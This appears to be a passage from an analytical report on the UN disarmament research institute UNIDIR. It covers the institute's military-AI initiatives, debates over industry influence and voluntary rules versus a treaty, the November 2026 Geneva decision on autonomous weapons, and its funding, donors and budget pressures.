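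Switzerland and Pakistan hosted a briefing with UNIDIR on the morning of the launch, and the Swiss State Secretary, Alexandre Fasel, was due to speak at the evening reception. In its invitation, UNIDIR (2026) also promised speeches from "founding partners" but did not name them. An advisory council provides expert input, and a consultative Forum is open to governments, companies and others.

Geiss announced that the Forum would start work on 22 October 2026 and called it the first of its kind in the UN system. The Forum has taken on the industry framework, the lexicon and the question of how to stop armed groups from using AI to plan and carry out operations.

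UNIDIR is adding another forum to address the problem of too many unconnected efforts, but it says the Centre will complement existing initiatives and not duplicate them. On the Centre's page, it argues that a permanent centre can keep people talking between temporary summits and UN working groups. The argument is reasonable, given that the UN's own talks on military AI in 2026 lasted three days, but it will only hold if governments bring the Forum's work into those talks.

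### Should companies help write the rules?

At the RAISE session in June 2025, George Aden Maggett, a judge at the Supreme Court of Egypt, asked who is responsible when powerful technology companies are in rich countries and the people at risk live elsewhere. He connected the question to civilian deaths in current wars. At the Global Conference that March, Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a military software company, had acknowledged another part of the problem, which is that his firm also has to make a profit.

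Neither man accused UNIDIR of letting companies write their own rules, but their points raise a worry about the industry framework. A company that sells AI to armies has good reason to prefer guidelines that it already meets, or that would be expensive for a smaller competitor to meet.

UNIDIR argues that nobody can write workable rules without the people who build the systems. Gosia Loy, then co-deputy head of the institute, called their involvement from the outset "absolutely indispensable". Michael Karimian of Microsoft made a similar case at the RAISE session, arguing that companies can spot risks early and have responsibilities under the UN's principles on business and human rights. UNIDIR says governments, academics and civil society are also helping to develop the framework, which is based on international law.

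Companies' expertise is a strong reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to keep their contributions anonymous. UNIDIR and OHCHR held their industry roundtable at the REAIM summit behind closed doors, under a rule that lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This rule encourages people to speak honestly about their products' faults, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which company asked for which change. Microsoft's position deserves particular attention because the company is UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, a named contributor to the framework and a donor to the institute.

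### Voluntary guidelines and binding law

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object more broadly that governments have talked for long enough. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots urged states to begin negotiating a legal instrument that November. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also called for negotiations on a new protocol. The campaigners are criticizing governments, not UNIDIR, but their objection could also apply to UNIDIR's work if a government cites a conference or a set of voluntary guidelines as proof that it is dealing with the problem.

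Geiss's defenders can say that he supports binding rules where he thinks they are possible. In October 2026 he said that states were increasingly echoing the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Participants at the Tokyo seminar also noted that voluntary rules, or "soft law", can become effectively binding if they have strong political support. UNIDIR has been looking for lessons in cyber security, where states already have voluntary norms, and published *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) on how to apply those lessons to military AI.

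Outside UNIDIR, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that the debate needs to move past a "ban or bust" attitude. That leaves room for measures short of a complete ban, including legally binding ones.

So far there is little sign that voluntary work has held up a treaty. The treaty's opponents would probably embrace voluntary work if it were a convenient substitute, but the United States would not sign even the non-binding REAIM recommendations in February. The risk of delay could grow if the industry framework succeeds, because companies and governments could then offer it in place of a law.

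### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The first real test of Geiss's forecast came on 21 November 2026, when the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished a week of talks in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Most states supported work towards a treaty, but they decide by consensus under the convention, so any single state could block it.

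*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, and is openly disappointed with the result. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters were offering an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

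States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They can now start drafting rules but have not decided whether to make them legally binding. The Associated Press reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking.

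The result is a slight advance on the convention's previous review conference in 2021, when states agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", according to Stop Killer Robots. In 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, and they have now agreed to work on the instrument itself.

Geiss's June forecast concerned a convention on all military AI, so the Geneva decision does not directly confirm it. But the decision makes his caution look well founded, since states could not agree to negotiate binding rules even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject. It also suggests that his three principles may be of limited help in a negotiation, because a government can accept that humans should control the use of force and still refuse any text that would prohibit a weapon. His October remark about growing support for a treaty was also accurate.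 Most states in Geneva wanted one, but under the consensus rule Russia's refusal was enough to stop them.

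## How has UNIDIR grown, and who pays for it?

UNIDIR's revenue nearly doubled and its staff more than doubled between 2020, the last full year before Geiss took office, and 2025. But revenue fell by about a tenth in 2025, and the institute spent more than it took in. Nearly all its money comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can stop giving.

The Director's annual reports give these figures:

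| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 6.85 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| Spending ($ million) | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Donors | 25 | 26 | 33 | 37 | 46 | 44 |
| Full-time posts | 32 | 36 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 77 |
| Publications | 52 | 58 | 98 | 96 | 132 | 132 |
| Events | 48 | 78 | 132 | 148 | 187 | 175 |
| Participants (approximate) | 7,500 | 9,000 | 9,500 | 11,000 | 10,500 | 21,000 |
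| Unearmarked share of donor money | 16% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

### Where the growth came from

Revenue rose most in 2023, by $5 million. Germany and the European Union supplied about $3 million of the increase, judging by UNIDIR's donor table for 2022 and the United Nations' table for 2023. UNIDIR added 17 posts that year, but 7.5 of them belonged to the project on how people leave armed groups, which it had recently taken over.

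Geiss probably deserves some credit for UNIDIR's funding. In 2021 UNIDIR gave its programme heads more responsibility for fundraising, and by 2023 every branch was raising money year-round under his direction. However, this account comes from his own reports, and demand was rising anyway as war returned to Europe and AI advanced. In 2023 a staffing specialist hired by UNIDIR at the request of the UN's budget advisers concluded that the demand justified the extra staff.

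Two donors caused most of the fall in 2025. The United States cut its contribution from $1.8 million to $150,000, and Germany cut its from $3.4 million to $2 million. Increased contributions from Italy, Spain and the EU offset about two-thirds of the loss. According to UNIDIR, the US funding freeze early in the year immediately affected six posts.

### How comparable are the years?

The donor totals match UNIDIR's tables only if UN bodies, including the UN's regular budget, count as donors. Without them, the number of donors still rose from 23 in 2020 to 40 in 2025.

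Publication counts are harder to compare. The United Nations' list for 2020 counts a report and its translations as one item, and a series of ten papers as one item. The 132 publications of 2025 include 21 translations. Without the translations, the total still roughly doubled, from 52 to 111.

Attendance doubled between 2024 and 2025, mostly because of the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. Watching a panel online takes much less commitment than travelling to one, so the total is a poor measure of how deeply people engaged with the work.

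The staff figures depend on the date and on what UNIDIR counts. Two of the 77 posts in 2025 were vacant. For 2023, the Director's report gives 58 posts, while UNIDIR's *Roundup Outlook 2024* (2024) gives 66 full-time personnel. The institute was hiring quickly at the time and had 71 posts by spring 2024, which may explain the gap.

The funding figures have smaller discrepancies. UNIDIR later restated the unearmarked share for 2020 as 15%. It also now records each contribution in the year the donor intended it for, not the year of the agreement, so the table is not directly comparable with reports from before 2020.

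### The Security and Technology Programme

UNIDIR has published staffing tables by programme since 2022. The Security and Technology Programme had 9.5 posts in 2022, 10.5 in 2023, 18.5 in 2024 and 20.5 in 2025. It overtook conventional arms as the largest programme in 2024 and now has more than a quarter of all posts. The annual reports do not break down income or spending by programme.

Space security, the other technology programme, is much smaller. In 2022, soon after it became a separate programme, its only staff member was an associate researcher. By 2025 it had 4.5 posts, but the staffing table still listed no head of programme.

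### What the UN pays for

UNIDIR receives a yearly grant, or subvention, from the UN's regular budget. In 2025 the grant was $786,442, about 6% of the institute's revenue. More than nine-tenths of it paid for two posts: Geiss's and that of the Executive Officer, who manages administration. The rest paid for quarterly briefings to the UN's regional groups and three events outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

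In 2020 the grant was only $276,200. The General Assembly more than doubled it for 2022, but voluntary income then grew too, so the UN's share stayed small. The statute allows a far larger grant, up to half of the voluntary funding according to UNIDIR. That limit would have been roughly $5.5 million in 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (December 2024) invited the Secretary-General to assess what the institute needed. The Office for Disarmament Affairs carried out the assessment and concluded that the grant should cover five more posts: the Deputy Director, three heads of programme (including the head of Security and Technology) and the head of communications. The UN's financial crisis began soon afterwards, and the extra money has not yet come.

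### Why research follows the donors

Because research depends on donors, most researchers work on contractor agreements, which make it easier to expand a programme when money arrives and shrink it when a donor leaves. UNIDIR charges most donors 13% for administrative support, but charges the EU and UN agencies 7%.

Donors also decide much of what the money is for. In 2025 they earmarked 44% of it tightly for particular purposes and 49% more loosely for a programme. Only 7%, or about $910,000, came without conditions. Restrictions were looser than in 2024, when 59% was tightly earmarked, but UNIDIR had slightly more unconditional money in 2020, when it was half the size. Almost all the growth since then has been in money that Geiss cannot move freely between subjects.

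Aid rules also put pressure on UNIDIR's funding. Some governments fund the institute from their development budgets, and the OECD decides how much of a contribution counts as aid. In 2021 only 27% counted, which UNIDIR said was too low for some donors, and several expected agreements fell through. The overall figure has been 36% since 2024, but work on conventional arms and on how people leave armed groups counts in full. The rest of the institute's work, including AI, must therefore average less than 36%, which gives development ministries less reason to pay for it.

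### Who gives the money

In 2025 the EU gave $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, together about 36% of voluntary contributions. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave more than $900,000. The EU and European governments (not counting Russia and Türkiye) provided more than four-fifths of the total.

UNIDIR emphasizes that its donors come from every UN regional group and include all five permanent members of the Security Council. This range is useful diplomatically, because no major power can easily dismiss the institute as its rivals' project, but it brings in little money. The five permanent members together gave about 8% of its funding, and only about 5% after UNIDIR refunded nearly $300,000 to the United States, twice what the Americans had given that year. China gave $20,000, and Cameroon and Sri Lanka gave just over $600 each.

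Microsoft gave $250,000, more than any of the five permanent members of the Security Council except Britain. It had given the same amount in 2020, before Geiss arrived, and appears in the donor table for every year since except 2022. UNIDIR has tried to attract more such donors, and in 2024 the number of private and other non-state donors rose from two to nine. These nine provided only 2% of donor revenue, and most of that came from Microsoft.

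### Does the money threaten independence?

These accounts contain no evidence that a donor has changed a finding. UNIDIR recommended a UN process on military AI, although Russia and the United States, both donors in 2025, voted that December against even three days of talks. This is a fairly weak test of donor influence because neither country gives much, and a report that angered Germany or the EU would be a better test.

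The choice of subjects is more vulnerable to donor influence. UNIDIR has very little unearmarked money to pay for a study that no donor wants, however useful it might be to small states. It could publish only honest work and still neglect questions that European governments find uninteresting or awkward.

Microsoft's gift was only 2% of contributions. UNIDIR spent an average of about $177,000 per post in 2025, so the gift would have covered between one and two posts, and the institute could survive without it. The greater concern is Microsoft's part in RAISE and the industry framework. UNIDIR's donor tables list how much each donor gave but not what the money was for, so they do not show whether Microsoft paid for work on rules that might apply to its own products.

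UNIDIR has several safeguards besides the statute and the trustees' oversight. It publishes each donor's contribution. In 2020, under Dwan, it adopted guiding principles for dealing with private and philanthropic donors, and had revised them by 2023. In 2021 it revived an arrangement under which the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, vets private money. In 2022 UNIDIR received more than $500,000 through the foundation from Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation.

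These are sensible precautions, but the annual reports do not set out the terms of the guiding principles, such as any limit on how much one company may give. The tables list Microsoft's money as a direct contribution, and it is unclear whether the foundation vetted it. Publishing the principles and the purpose of each corporate gift would take little effort and would answer most of these doubts.

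### Research partners

UNIDIR can also draw ideas from more people without finding more funders. In 2023 it launched the Global Disarmament Research Network, which groups outside experts by subject. The first four groups covered nuclear weapons, military AI, security spending, and the overlap between biological and chemical weapons. UNIDIR added a group on international law in cyberspace in 2024 and one on space security in 2025.

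Twelve universities and research organisations joined the space group to map threats in orbit and their consequences. They include Georgetown University in Washington, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Ural Federal University in Russia, the University of the West Indies and the Maldives Space Research Organization. The project is worthwhile because it has American, Chinese and Russian researchers working on the same map while formal space talks are close to an impasse. It also includes views from countries that contribute little or nothing to the budget.

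UNIDIR's closest partner within the UN is the Office for Disarmament Affairs. Together they run a yearly course for new diplomats in Geneva, which had 47 participants in 2025. UNIDIR also works with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Organization of American States. In 2024 it partnered with Tsinghua University, where Geiss gave his lecture in 2026.

### Austerity and the 2027 deficit

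In 2025 UNIDIR stopped creating posts and expanding its offices, shortened contracts for vacant posts, and restricted travel to essential trips. It covered the year's $900,000 deficit with money carried over from earlier years, so the cuts did not reduce its output much. A temporary, more junior officer now helps Geiss with planning and coordination in place of a Deputy Director.

Keeping good researchers may become harder. UNIDIR pays its contractors in dollars, which have lost value against the Swiss franc, the currency used in Geneva. It raised their salaries slightly each year from 2023 to 2025 but has budgeted no increase for 2026. The institute's rent has risen from $60,000 to $130,000 a year, and it is reconsidering where to base its staff.

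The UN has also cut many of its budgets by 20%, and UNIDIR is asking for an exemption. A cut of that size would reduce UNIDIR's UN grant to $629,154. The Director and Executive Officer posts cost about $719,000 in 2025, so UNIDIR would need other funding to cover even those two.

For 2027, UNIDIR projects revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million, a deficit of $4.2 million. The forecast is deliberately cautious, and recent ones have been too pessimistic. In July 2025 UNIDIR expected a $5.8 million deficit for 2026, but a year later it expected to roughly break even. If the 2027 forecast is right, the institute could cover the deficit from its balance and have $6.4 million left. A second deficit of that size would leave about $2.2 million, around the minimum reserve it wants to keep.

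UNIDIR's 2026 budget includes an unusual $1.2 million grant from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, received in the first quarter. Without it, UNIDIR would be expecting a deficit of more than $1 million. Kindora's funding directory entry, *FAIG Project Funding for International Geneva Adaptation*, states that the foundation supports projects run from Geneva and excludes regular activities. The Centre of Excellence, which opened in June, would seem to fit these criteria, but UNIDIR's report does not state what the grant was for or connect it to the Centre.

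### What the UN80 Initiative could change

The UN80 Initiative might save UNIDIR some money, but probably not much. The institute already buys financial, personnel and computer services from the UN Office at Geneva, and another UN agency administers its contractors. Together these services cost just under $1 million in 2025, or about 7% of spending. Even a large saving on them would cover only a small part of the deficit projected for 2027.

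The risk to autonomy is more serious. Besides the proposal to place UNIDIR in the Office for Disarmament Affairs, officials have considered merging it with the UN Institute for Training and Research, from which it separated in the 1980s. The merger was on a list of restructuring ideas that PassBlue (2025) posted in May 2025.

Other institutes already face such mergers. According to UNSSC's *General Assembly adopts resolution endorsing merger* (2026), the Assembly agreed on 3 September 2026 to merge the UN System Staff College into the same training institute, with a target date of January 2027. IISD's *UNSG Briefs Member States on UN80 Structural, Programmatic Changes* describes Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal to move the UN's institute for social development research into the UN University. He said member states would decide the final direction of the reforms. That gives UNIDIR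 some protection, since the Assembly adopted its statute and has repeatedly praised its work.

The plan that Geiss and Nakamitsu proposed in June keeps the statute, but UNIDIR's autonomy also depends on everyday decisions. The Office for Disarmament Affairs has to work with every government, so its managers might hesitate over a report that embarrassed one. If the "more integrated model" of 2028 means shared planning and accounting, UNIDIR's researchers may hardly notice. It would matter much more if the Office gained a say in whom UNIDIR hires, what it publishes or which donors it approaches.
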